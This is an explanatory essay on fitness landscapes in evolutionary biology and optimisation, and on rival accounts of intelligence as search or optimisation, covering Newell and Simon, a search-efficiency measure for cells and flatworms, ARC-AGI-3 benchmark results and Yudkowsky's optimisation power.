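# Fitness landscapes as a model of search, and whether general intelligence is search over a space of possibilities

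## Fitness landscapes, objective functions and local optima

A fitness landscape is a model of search that consists of a set of possibilities, a rule for which possibilities are neighbours, and a number, or height, for each one. In evolutionary biology the possibilities are usually genotypes (combinations of gene variants). Two genotypes are neighbours if a single mutation turns one into the other, and the height is fitness, meaning reproductive success. In this model, natural selection is a climb in which a population moves repeatedly from one genotype to a fitter neighbour. The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the model in 1932.

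Computer scientists use the same three parts to describe optimisation, such as the search for the best timetable or circuit design. Some researchers also describe intelligence this way, as an efficient search for good outcomes under constraints, but others reject that description. The dispute is partly about what a search is and how it can fail, and a very small landscape can show both.

A local optimum, or peak, is a point with no better neighbour, while the global optimum is the best point in the whole space. Uphill search is any method that moves only to better neighbours. Programmers call it hill climbing, and biologists call it an adaptive walk. It stops at the first peak it reaches, even if that peak is not the global optimum.

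### A landscape with three genes

If an organism has three genes, each with an old variant, written 0, and a new one, written 1, eight genotypes are possible. Each genotype has three neighbours, because a mutation can change any one of the three genes.

| Genotype | Fitness | Fitter neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1.0 | 100, 010 |
| 100 | 1.2 | none (peak) |
| 010 | 1.1 | none (peak) |
| 001 | 0.9 | 000, 011 |
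| 110 | 0.8 | 100, 010, 111 |
| 101 | 0.7 | 100, 001, 111 |
| 011 | 1.05 | 010, 111 |
| 111 | 2.0 | none (peak) |

The landscape has three peaks, and 111 is the global optimum. A population that starts at 000 cannot reach it by climbing. The only fitter neighbours of 000 are 100 and 010, which are both peaks, so the walk ends after one step at a fitness of 1.2 or 1.1. There are six shortest routes from 000 to 111, one for each order in which the three mutations can occur, and each includes a step that lowers fitness.

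From 001, a walk can move up to 000, which leads to one of the low peaks, or to 011, from which it can move up to either 010 or 111. Where it ends therefore depends on the rule for choosing among fitter neighbours. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a random adaptive walk, which takes any fitter neighbour with equal probability, from a greedy walk, which always takes the fittest. From 001, a greedy walk goes to 011 and then to 111. A random walk reaches 111 only one time in four, because it has to choose 011 over 000 and then 111 over 010. A greedy walk can still end at a low peak, since from 000 it moves to 100 and stops.

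Biologists call the number of local optima in a landscape its ruggedness, and how often paths that only go uphill lead to the highest peaks its navigability. Srivastava and colleagues point out that neither term has one agreed measure. On the three-gene landscape, a greedy walk ends at 111 from five of the eight genotypes (counting 111 itself), and a random walk from a randomly chosen genotype ends there about 31% of the time.

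Peaks also depend on the neighbour rule, so whether a search gets stuck depends on the moves available to it. If up to two genes could change in one step, 100 and 010 would both be neighbours of 111 and would no longer be peaks. The search would then have six neighbours to try at each step instead of three.

### Why there can be more than one peak

Multiple peaks come from epistasis, the dependence of one mutation's effect on which other mutations are present. On the genotype 000, the first mutation adds 0.2 to fitness, the second adds 0.1 and the third subtracts 0.1. The genotype 110, which has the first two mutations, has a fitness of 0.8. Without epistasis, the effects would add, so 110 would have a fitness of 1.3 and be the only peak, and every uphill walk would end there.

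*Statistical Physics of Evolutionary Trajectories on Fitness Landscapes* (2013) classifies epistasis by how a mutation's effect changes with genetic background. In magnitude epistasis, only the size of the effect changes. For example, the third mutation lowers the fitness of 000 by 0.1 and that of 010 by 0.05. In sign epistasis, a mutation that is beneficial on one background is harmful on another. The first mutation raises the fitness of 000 by 0.2 but lowers that of 001 by the same amount. In reciprocal sign epistasis, each of two mutations reverses the sign of the other's effect. The first and second mutations each raise the fitness of 000, but either one lowers fitness if the other is already present.

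A landscape needs at least one case of reciprocal sign epistasis to have two peaks, and Srivastava and colleagues cite a more general theorem that *n* peaks require at least *n* − 1 cases. The three-gene landscape has three peaks and three such cases, one more than the minimum. However, mathematicians have shown that, with very many genes, nearly every pair can show reciprocal sign epistasis while the landscape still has a single peak. *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (2026) likewise finds that landscapes with similar amounts of reciprocal sign epistasis can differ substantially in their number of peaks, because the pattern of interactions among the genes also matters. Looking at small parts of a landscape is therefore not a reliable way to tell how many peaks it has.

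### Wright's rugged landscape

Wright presented his landscape at the Sixth International Congress of Genetics. According to Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, Wright's mentor E. M. East had feared that biologists would not follow the ideas without pictures. Wright considered a thousand genes with ten variants each, which allow 10^1000 combinations. Skipper and Dietrich (2012), in *Sewall Wright's Adaptive Landscape*, report that he estimated there were 10^800 peaks. He expected so many because he thought genes interact strongly, so a variant that is useful in one combination is likely to be harmful in another. He drew the landscape as a contour map with hills and valleys, though he knew that a faithful drawing would need about 9,000 dimensions.

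On Wright's account, selection carries a species to the nearest peak and then holds it there. If the whole population in the example has genotype 100, any single mutation lowers fitness, so selection removes it. Reaching 111 would take two particular mutations at once. Wright (1942), in *Statistical Genetics and Evolution*, put mutation rates at about one in 100,000 per generation or less. At a rate of one in 100,000, both mutations would occur together in about one birth in ten billion.

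Sexual reproduction makes things worse by breaking up good combinations of genes. Suppose that one 111 does appear, and that organisms carry a single copy of each gene, mate at random and pass on each gene independently. The 111 has 1.67 times the fitness of the rest (2.0 against 1.2). But its mates are all 100s, so only a quarter of the offspring inherit both new variants, compared with half if the two were always inherited together. The number of 111s therefore shrinks by about a sixth in each generation, and the fittest genotype dies out. Crow (1994), in *Sewall Wright*, traces Wright's theory to the worry that evolution may need combinations of genes that are harmful individually, and that selection in a large sexual population will not ordinarily assemble them.

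Wright also used a second version of the landscape, in which a point stands for a whole population instead of a single genotype. His 1932 diagram ran the two together, a confusion that Skipper and Dietrich trace through decades of later argument. In the population version each axis is the frequency of a gene variant, from 0 to 1, and the height is the population's mean fitness, W. For organisms with two copies of each gene, constant fitnesses and random mating, Wright gave the change in a variant's frequency q over one generation as

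Δq = [q(1 − q) / 2W] × dW/dq

The last term is the slope of the landscape along that axis. A variant becomes more common if an increase would raise mean fitness, and rarer if it would lower it. The factor q(1 − q) is zero when all organisms or none have the variant, because selection cannot act without variation. A population that follows this rule climbs until the slopes are zero and stops near a peak, whether or not there are higher peaks elsewhere. Mutation keeps it slightly off the top.

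### The shifting balance theory

Chance can also move a population, through genetic drift. Gene frequencies change randomly from one generation to the next because the parents' reproductive cells are only a sample of the available genes. In a population of N breeding individuals, the frequency q of a variant typically changes by √[q(1 − q)/(2N)] per generation. For a variant at 50%, that is five percentage points when N is 50 and 0.035 points when N is one million.

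Wright wrote in 1932 that "to evolve, the species must not be under strict control of natural selection." He compared several ways a species might leave its peak, and Pigliucci lists them. More mutation or weaker selection only spreads the population down the slopes. A small, closely inbred population wanders off the peak and eventually goes extinct. A change in the environment can bring a species to a new peak, but slowly. Wright preferred a species divided into many small local groups with a little migration between them.

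Wright called the process the shifting balance. Coyne, Barton and Turelli doubt that it explains much adaptation in nature. Their 1997 paper, *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution*, divides it into three phases. First, drift moves a local group down off its peak and across a valley. Selection then moves the group up a higher peak on the other side. Finally, the fitter group sends out more migrants than its neighbours, and the new combination of genes spreads through the species.

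In the three-gene example, the second and third mutations are both harmful while they are rare within a local group of 100s, so drift has to make them more common. Once more than about 30% of the group carry each mutation, the two occur together often enough that both raise mean fitness, and selection then spreads them through the group.

Wright worked through a similar case. Two recessive variants each lower fitness by 0.001, but together they raise it by 0.01, and the species is divided into groups of 1,000. If groups exchange 1% of their members each generation, they stay close to the common type. At 0.1% an occasional group approaches the better combination, and at 0.01% most groups have it. Migration therefore has to be low enough for groups to diverge but high enough for a successful combination to spread. Wright wrote that drifting groups may move "occasionally even down hill".

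### Fisher's smooth landscape

The British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher had proposed a geometric model of evolution in 1930, which *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts with Wright's. The axes of Fisher's model are traits of the organism instead of genes. One combination of traits is best, and fitness falls smoothly with distance from it. A population cannot stop on the wrong peak, because there is only one. However, large mutations nearly always overshoot when an organism is close to the optimum. If the best value of some trait is 10, for example, a mutation that adds 3 is perfect for an organism at 7 but harmful for one at 9, which it takes to 12.

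The two models conflict less than they appear to, since they use different spaces. Suppose the optimal value of a trait is 10, an organism starts at 8, and two mutations each add 3. Either mutation alone brings the trait to 11, which is closer to the optimum, but both together bring it to 14, which is further away than 8. The space of traits has one peak, but the space of genotypes has two, one at each single mutant, because the mutations show reciprocal sign epistasis.

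Fisher objected to Wright's picture of hills because of the number of dimensions. A point is a peak only if every direction from it leads down, and more genes mean more directions that might lead up. He therefore expected a landscape with many dimensions to look like a single peak with ridges along it, where mutation and selection would be enough. The quarrel lasted until Fisher's death. Crow thought it quite possible that both men were right, and that Fisher's process was the usual one while Wright's produced some innovations.

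### Objective functions and search methods

In computing, an objective function takes the place of fitness. It gives each possibility a height, and higher means better. For a school timetable, the height might be the negative of the number of clashes, and two timetables might be neighbours if swapping two lessons turns one into the other. An uphill search through timetables can get stuck for the same reason as the population at 100, and programmers have several ways of dealing with this.

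The crudest way to escape a local optimum is to restart the search from another point. Greedy walks on the three-gene landscape reach 111 from five of the eight genotypes, so the probability that three random starts all fail is (3/8)³, or about 5%. Restarting works well here because there are few genotypes and most of them lead to 111.

Gradient descent reverses uphill search. It applies when the possibilities are continuous numbers and the aim is to make an error small. The program calculates the slope of the error at its current position and steps downhill by an amount proportional to the slope. If the error is x², the slope at x = 3 is 6, and with a step size of 0.1 the program moves to 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, then to 1.92, and so on towards zero. Engineers train neural networks this way. Wright's equation has the same form with the sign reversed, and its step size is q(1 − q)/2W. Gradient descent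 can also get stuck, because it stops where the slope is zero, which may be far from the lowest point.

Simulated annealing, named after the slow cooling of metal, allows steps to worse positions. The program picks a neighbour at random and moves there if it is better. If the neighbour is worse by an amount Δ, the program still moves with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T starts high and falls during the search. If the search is at 100 and T is 0.2, a step to 110 is worse by 0.4, so the program accepts it with probability exp(−0.4/0.2) = exp(−2), about 13.5%. All three neighbours of 110 are better than it, and one of them is 111. Leaving 111 is much less likely, because even its best neighbour is worse by 0.95, and the program accepts that step with a probability of only 0.9%. By the time T has fallen to 0.05, the chance of accepting the step from 100 to 110 is about 0.03%,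 and the method is almost the same as ordinary uphill search. Temperature plays roughly the same role as drift in Wright's theory, except that a programmer sets it and lowers it on a schedule.

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions. In each round it scores them, copies the better ones, changes some copies at random and makes other candidates by recombination, which joins parts of two parents. Recombination permits jumps that no single mutation could make. A population that contains both 100 and 011 can produce 111 in one step, with the first gene from one parent and the other two from the second. But a cross between the two low peaks, 100 and 010, can produce only two new candidates, 110 and 000, both worse than either parent. Recombination also breaks up good combinations, as Wright showed in his argument about sex, so its value depends on the landscape.

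### What evolution lacks

Evolution and these programs both produce variants, retain the better ones and can reach only what lies within a few steps. But an engineer writes a program's objective function before the search begins and can check the result against it, while evolution has no purpose written in advance. Fitness summarises how many descendants organisms leave in conditions that keep changing, so the heights of the landscape change too. If a shift in climate temporarily raised the fitness of 110 to 1.3, a population at 100 could climb to 111 without drift.

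Evolution has no foresight either. A local group that drifts from 100 to 110 does so by accident, not because there is a high peak beyond the valley. A chess player who gives up a piece is also worse off at first, but chooses the loss in order to force checkmate.

Biologists themselves have found it hard to describe fitness landscapes without implying a purpose. Coyne and colleagues find Wright's praise of the shifting balance as fast and efficient vaguely teleological, and they see no reason to think that evolution works in the most efficient way. Pigliucci suggests that selection may only remove organisms that are not good enough, in which case a population on a low peak has no problem to solve. That is a fair reply to Wright, who called the passage from lower to higher peaks "the problem of evolution", but it doesn't change the geometry, since the population at 100 stays where it is on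 either view.

### Three senses of "intelligence is search"

The claim that intelligence is search can mean that an outer search, such as evolution or the training of a neural network, produced the intelligent system. Evolution produced human brains, but it also produced oak trees, so being produced by search is not enough to make something intelligent.

A stronger claim is that the system performs an internal search while it works, generating options, comparing them and picking one. A chess program does this when it examines thousands of continuations before each move, but a knee-jerk reflex does not, although an outer search shaped it.

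The remaining sense of search depends only on results. An observer can compare how good an outcome is with what blind search would have found, and can treat the system as if it had searched, regardless of its internal process. For example, a random draw from the eight genotypes gives 111 one time in eight. A device that always gives 111 beats those odds by the same margin whether it used hill climbing, used simulated annealing or had the answer stored from the start.

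Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others. Gradient descent is clearly an outer search, because engineers write the code that carries it out. The network it trains may answer a question from memory, by a fixed rule or by a search of its own, and researchers have to examine the network itself to find out which.

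## The view that intelligence is heuristic search through a problem space

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, argued in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published in 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, that intelligent systems solve problems by internal search. They called these systems "physical symbol systems", meaning machines that store patterns standing for things and have processes for changing them. Their main examples were people and computers. The heuristic search hypothesis is that such a system solves a problem by generating symbol structures and modifying them step by step until one is a solution. Newell and Simon generalised this hypothesis from twenty years of building programs, and compared its standing to that of the germ theory of disease.

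On Newell and Simon's account, a problem consists of a test for recognising solutions and a generator that produces candidates. A person has a problem when they can test for a solution but their generator does not immediately produce one. In chess, for example, it is easy to test for checkmate and to generate legal moves, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves. Newell and Simon used this account to answer the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how anyone can look for something they do not already know. Their answer was that the seeker only needs to be able to recognise it.

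The generator works in a problem space, which consists of the states a problem solver can represent and the moves between them. A problem space is similar to a fitness landscape, except that its states need no heights, because the test may give only a yes or a no. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that makes promising options come up early. Newell and Simon held that, for a system with limited resources, intelligence consists in "making wise choices" about what to do next.

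### An equation solved without trial and error

Their simplest example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. Suppose it is 7X + 3 = 2X + 15. The test is to substitute a number for X and check whether the two sides are equal. A generator that tries 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on will never finish, because the solution is 2.4.

A better generator uses the fact that subtracting the same quantity from both sides, or dividing both sides by the same number, does not change the solution. It compares the equation with the target form, "X = a number", and removes whatever does not fit. Subtracting 2X gives 5X + 3 = 15, subtracting 3 gives 5X = 12, and dividing by 5 gives X = 2.4. The same three steps solve every equation of this type that has a single solution, with no wrong guesses.

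This generator uses rules about what leaves the solution unchanged, which are the same for every equation, and the difference between the current equation and the desired form, which changes at each step. Choosing actions that reduce such a difference is called means-ends analysis. It was the core of the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw built in about 1957, partly from records of people thinking aloud as they solved problems.

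Means-ends analysis resembles uphill search, with closeness to the goal as the height, and it can get stuck in the same way. For example, someone who has nearly solved a Rubik's cube usually has to disturb finished parts to place the last pieces. The General Problem Solver could get unstuck because it combined means-ends analysis with a form of depth-first search, which follows one line of moves and returns to an earlier choice if that line fails.

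### How search trees grow

Most problems allow several moves at each step. If every state leads to B others, a search D moves deep has to cover B^D sequences of moves. With 30 legal moves in each chess position, a search six moves deep has to cover 30^6, or 729 million, sequences. If the generator proposes only three moves in each position, there are 3^6, or 729. In the algebra example, B is 1, so there is only one sequence, however long it gets.

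Chess programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. A hundred lines are too few to look two moves ahead with 30 options at each move, which takes 900, but enough to look six moves ahead with two options at each move, which takes 64. Newell and Simon concluded that grandmasters save effort mainly by considering few moves in each position, rather than by looking less far ahead. They thought a master recognises something like 50,000 patterns of pieces, each of which suggests what to do.

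An expert who knows enough goes straight to the answer, so the amount of search is a poor measure of intelligence. This leaves the hypothesis open to the complaint that it excludes very little. If a procedure that never has to choose between options counts as search, it is hard to think of problem solving that wouldn't. Newell and Simon answered that a problem is hard because of the search it would require without intelligence, and they credited intelligence with avoiding that search.

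They were too pessimistic about brute force, which they thought was an unpromising way to play good chess, although they knew of no theoretical reason against it. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining roughly 200 million positions a second. At least in chess, a machine can make up for generating moves less selectively by searching fast enough.

### Three conditions for intelligence

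Newell and Simon gave three conditions for knowledge to reduce a search. The solutions must follow some pattern in the space, the system must be able to detect that pattern, and the process that generates candidate solutions must respond to it.

A combination lock with four wheels of ten digits shows how much this can matter. The lock has 10,000 possible codes, so a thief who works through them without clues needs about 5,000 tries on average. If each wheel clicks at its correct digit, the thief can set the wheels one at a time, which takes an average of 5.5 tries per wheel, or 22 in all. But the click is useless if the thief can't hear it, or hears it and keeps trying the codes in order. If the space has no structure at all, no method has an advantage over any other, as the no-free-lunch theorems later made precise.

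Describing a problem differently can remove the need to search. Suppose someone cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying every arrangement would take a person a very long time. But the two missing squares have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes cannot cover the board.

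Newell and Simon admitted that this may only move the search from arrangements of dominoes to ways of describing the board. They said it was still an open question how a system comes up with a suitable problem space.

### From puzzles to cells

In 2025 the cognitive scientist Robert Chis-Ciure and the biologist Michael Levin extended the theory to organisms without brains in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*. The paper builds on a 2022 proposal by Chris Fields and Levin that cognition at every scale involves skill in navigating some space. The space need not be physical. A cell can move through possible patterns of gene activity, and a regenerating animal through possible body shapes. Chis-Ciure and Levin base their test of intelligence on William James's idea of reaching a fixed goal by variable means.

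Newell and Simon defined a problem space mainly by its states and moves. Chis-Ciure and Levin define it by five parts, and apply this definition to an amoeba that follows a chemical signal and a flatworm that regrows its head.

| Part | Meaning | Amoeba | Flatworm |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Configurations the system can be in | Activity of about 500 patches of its surface | Cell densities and voltages along the body |
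| Operators | Elementary moves, each with a cost | Pushing out a 3-micrometre projection about every 15 seconds | Division, migration and specialisation of cells |
| Constraints | Moves that are physically impossible | Projections that would tear the membrane | Growth that breaks the signals marking head and tail |
| Evaluation | A score for each state | Energy used per unit of distance | Departure from the normal body shape |
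| Horizon | Number of steps the system looks ahead | About 1 | About 22,000 |

They add the last three parts because organisms can change them as well as move within them. Interfering with the signals that mark head and tail, for instance, relaxes a constraint and can produce a worm with two heads.

The horizon is the weakest part of the scheme, because its value depends on the choice of time step and because a long delay isn't evidence that an animal predicts anything. Chis-Ciure and Levin calculate it by dividing a biological delay by a time step. For the amoeba, they divide the third of a second that the chemical takes to diffuse across the cell by 0.3 seconds. For the flatworm, they divide a six-hour phase of the stem cells' cycle by one second, which gives 21,600. With a step of 0.3 seconds, the flatworm's horizon would have been 72,000.

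### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin then propose a measure of intelligence, search efficiency:

K = log₁₀(cost of blind search / cost of the agent's search)

Both costs are averages for reaching a goal state, and blind search means a random walk through the same space with the same constraints. K is 0 for an agent that does no better than chance, and each additional point means a tenfold saving. The thief who listens for clicks, compared with one who works through the codes, has a K of log₁₀(5,000/22), or about 2.4. (A related measure, optimisation power, rates an outcome by how rarely chance would match it, regardless of what it cost.)

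On the three-gene landscape, a random walk from 000 takes ten mutations on average to reach 111. An agent that takes a direct route needs three, so its K is about 0.5. An uphill search from 000 never reaches 111, so its expected number of mutations is infinite and its K is lower than the random walk's. A search that gets stuck therefore has the lowest possible K, even if it stops at a good local optimum.

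In the first biological example, a *Dictyostelium* amoeba has to crawl 100 micrometres to food, about ten times its own length. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate the time for a blind search as L²/D, where L is the distance and D describes how quickly randomly moving cells spread out. With D between 30 and 40 square micrometres per minute, this gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They estimate that a cell following the chemical takes about 100 seconds. This makes it 150 to 200 times as efficient as blind search, so K is about 2.2 to 2.3.

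The flatworm example comes from a 2019 experiment by Emmons-Bell and colleagues, who kept flatworms in barium chloride, which disrupts the electrical signals between cells. About 83% of the worms lost their heads within three days. By day 37 they had grown new heads that tolerated barium, in which the activity of about 2,700 gene transcripts, or 2% of the total, had changed.

To estimate how long a blind search would take, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of those 2,700 transcripts. There are 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years to try them all. The worms took 37 days, so K is about 21, meaning they were roughly 10²¹ times faster than blind search.

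### How far K depends on the baseline

The flatworm's score depends almost entirely on the assumption that ten genes have to change. Chis-Ciure and Levin call this assumption very conservative, but the experiment did not establish how many changes were necessary. Assuming fewer changes gives very different scores, even with their other assumptions unchanged.

| Genes that must change | Possible combinations | Time to try them all | K |
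|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 million | 46 days | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 billion | 112 years | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 10 | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21.3 |

If two genes were enough, the worms would be barely faster than chance. The estimate also assumes that only one combination works, and each tenfold increase in the number of working combinations lowers K by about 1.

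The amoeba's score is steadier. Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that another standard formula, L²/2D, would halve the estimated time for a blind search and lower K by only 0.3. However, any such formula assumes a boundary, because a random walker on an endless line takes infinitely long on average to reach a given point. The figure of 100 seconds is also doubtful. If the cell advanced 3 micrometres every 15 seconds, as the description of its operators suggests, the journey would take 500 seconds, and the cell would be 30 to 40 times faster than a blind search.

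A further difficulty is that neither calculation uses the problem space set out for its organism, although Chis-Ciure and Levin insist that the random walk and the agent must share a space. The amoeba's states are patches of membrane, but its blind search is a walk across a dish. The flatworm's states are cell densities and voltages, but its blind search runs through sets of genes. They accept that the choice of space changes the result, and note that the random walk for a small brain circuit could run through connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of spikes. Each choice changes the number of possible states by orders of magnitude, which shifts K by a constant because K is a logarithm. Chis-Ciure and Levin consider it a virtue of K that researchers must state such choices openly.

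Openness helps, but it doesn't make the scores comparable. A K of 21 for the flatworm and 2 for the amoeba is no evidence that the flatworm is more intelligent, because the two baselines have nothing in common. Comparing two agents in the same space is much safer, because subtracting one K from the other cancels the shared blind-search baseline and leaves only the ratio of the resources the agents used.

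K can be added up across the stages of a task if the reductions in search multiply, as Chis-Ciure and Levin specify. But suppose two stages follow one another, and blind search takes 100 steps in each while the agent takes 10. The totals are 200 and 20, so K for the whole task is 1, the same as for each stage, not 2.

### Critics of cognition in simple organisms

Chis-Ciure and Levin reply to several critics of the wider research programme. Fred Adams argues that biologists who attribute learning or decisions to cells are stretching the words. He says real cognition requires representations, which stand for something, present it under a particular aspect and can be mistaken. Carrie Figdor objects that biologists should identify a function by its evolutionary history and physical basis, and so cannot freely extend it from one lineage to another. Loy and colleagues reviewed experiments on associative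 learning in single-celled organisms and found clear limitations and some failures to replicate.

The best reply to Adams comes from experiments on flatworms. Researchers can alter a worm's voltage pattern without changing its normal, one-headed anatomy. If they later cut the worm, its middle fragment grows two heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin argue that the pattern represents a body the worm does not yet have, and that such patterns can also be wrong. They answer Figdor that their models tie each part of the problem space to measured mechanisms. They accept Loy and colleagues' difficulties but think the evidence as a whole is encouraging.

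K does little to settle this argument, because a marble released on the side of a bowl would also have a high K. It reaches the bottom far sooner than a marble that moves at random. Chis-Ciure and Levin's verbal definition of intelligence includes reaching a goal despite unforeseen obstacles, which would rule the marble out, but the formula for K has no term for obstacles. They concede that K is not the same as cognition in Adams's sense.

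K also cannot show where the savings came from. Evolution may have given flatworms a general response to disturbed voltages that happens to work against barium. Much of the savings would then come from the outer search that shaped the worm, and the worm itself might have had little to search for.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

The French software engineer François Chollet also defines intelligence as a kind of efficiency, but efficiency in learning. In 2019 he proposed measuring general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than by how well it performs a given task. A program that plays Go superbly after millions of practice games has great skill but may have learned very inefficiently.

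Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on this basis. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its latest benchmark, a set of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the rules, the goal and a way to reach it. The designers excluded levels that a random player would win more than once in 10,000 attempts, apart from some introductory ones.

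The score depends on the number of actions. Ten people try each game, and the human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who complete it. If the baseline is *h* and the AI system takes *a* actions, its score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², with *h*/*a* capped at 1.15. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

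This avoids the main weakness of K, because both players face the same game and the comparison needs no blind search. But the score counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can get the same score whether it considers two plans or two million before each move. The benchmark therefore measures how efficiently a system explores the game, not how much it searches internally.

Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. In May, *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, reported on an analysis of 160 games. Some models noticed what individual actions did but didn't work out the rules of the game, the article says, and others mistook an unfamiliar game for a known one. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about key combinations as the arcade game *Breakout* and chose its moves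 accordingly, so in Newell and Simon's terms it was searching the wrong problem space.

Progress since then has been very fast. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It described the games in compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that, on average, the model used 51.7% fewer actions than people did. That is a difference in K of about 0.3.

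Scores vary with how much a model can retain between moves. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model saves, while other set-ups also keep its earlier reasoning. The latest standard scores below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The other figures come from ARC Prize's September report, ARC Prize's *Results* and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

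| Model | Standard set-up | Highest reported score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Newell and Simon anticipated the reason for this gap. They complained that programs used what they learned at one point in a search only at that point, and so had to rediscover the same facts elsewhere. The standard test set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. With its reasoning kept and older material summarised, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

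Chollet would still disagree with Newell and Simon about what a high score means when a model has practised on similar games. Newell and Simon count a chess master's 50,000 stored patterns as part of the master's intelligence. Chollet's definition discounts skill that comes from extensive preparation, and his foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard.

Some evidence suggests that preparation matters. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 raised the ARC-AGI-3 record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July, but improved much less on a private set of puzzle games by the researcher Guanghan Ning. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

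## The view that intelligence is constrained optimisation over outcomes

Newell and Simon explained intelligence by how a system searches. A rival view is that intelligence depends on which outcomes a system brings about, whatever happens inside it. The best-known version is in *Optimization* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI. He starts with the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a car, and shuffling the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always make the car worse. The designers had to find an arrangement within a tiny fraction of the possibilities, even though the Corolla isn't the best possible car.

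### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky measures how small the target is. An observer ranks all possible outcomes by the system's preferences, counts those at least as good as the one it achieved, and divides by the total. Optimisation power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction:

optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good / all outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, gives the example of a system that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the system scores 2 bits. If the genotypes on the three-gene landscape are ranked by fitness, the low peak, 100, also scores 2 bits, the global optimum, 111, scores 3, and the worst genotype, 101, scores 0. Each extra bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good, so for a 20-bit outcome that fraction is about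 one in a million.

A genotype drawn at random from the eight scores 1.1 bits on average, so a single result of a few bits is weak evidence of skill. The review extends the measure from outcomes to actions by averaging over the outcomes an action might lead to. A greedy walk from a random genotype then scores 2.6 bits, because it ends at 111 from five starting points, at 100 from two and at 010 from one.

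### From optimisation power to intelligence

Yudkowsky did not want to call evolution intelligent, although it has produced organisms that no engineer can match. Evolution needed billions of years and a planet full of organisms, while engineers use far less time and material. He therefore proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used, or asking how much optimisation had already gone into the system. His *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), written a month later, adds breadth as a requirement and defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

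*Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008) gives some of Yudkowsky's reasons. A definition of intelligence should not be specific to humans, as an IQ test is. He compares using such a test to designing an aeroplane with a "Fly-Q" test standardised on pigeons. The definition should also allow for creative shortcuts. Someone who wins a chess game by shooting the opponent has broken the rules of chess, but in real life a mind is not limited to moves on the board.

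Dividing by resources does not work as arithmetic, and Yudkowsky soon called it "handwaving". In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Dividing gives them the same score. But random guessing takes about 2⁴⁰ tries, or 1.1 trillion, to hit a 40-bit target, so if each guess took one operation, the first mind would be hardly better than chance. An 80-bit target would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ guesses, so the second mind would be 600 billion times faster than random guessing. The search efficiency K separates the two minds because it compares the resources each uses with those blind search would need.

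Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind outranks another if it gets better results from the same resources. Many pairs of minds would then have no ranking.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. They define intelligence as "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world", as quoted in Reason's critical review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*.

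*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, compares intelligence to an engine, which is anything that turns other forms of energy into motion. A rocket and a hamster in a wheel are both engines in this sense, though they have little in common internally. Similarly, systems that don't resemble a brain can predict or steer. The stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate.

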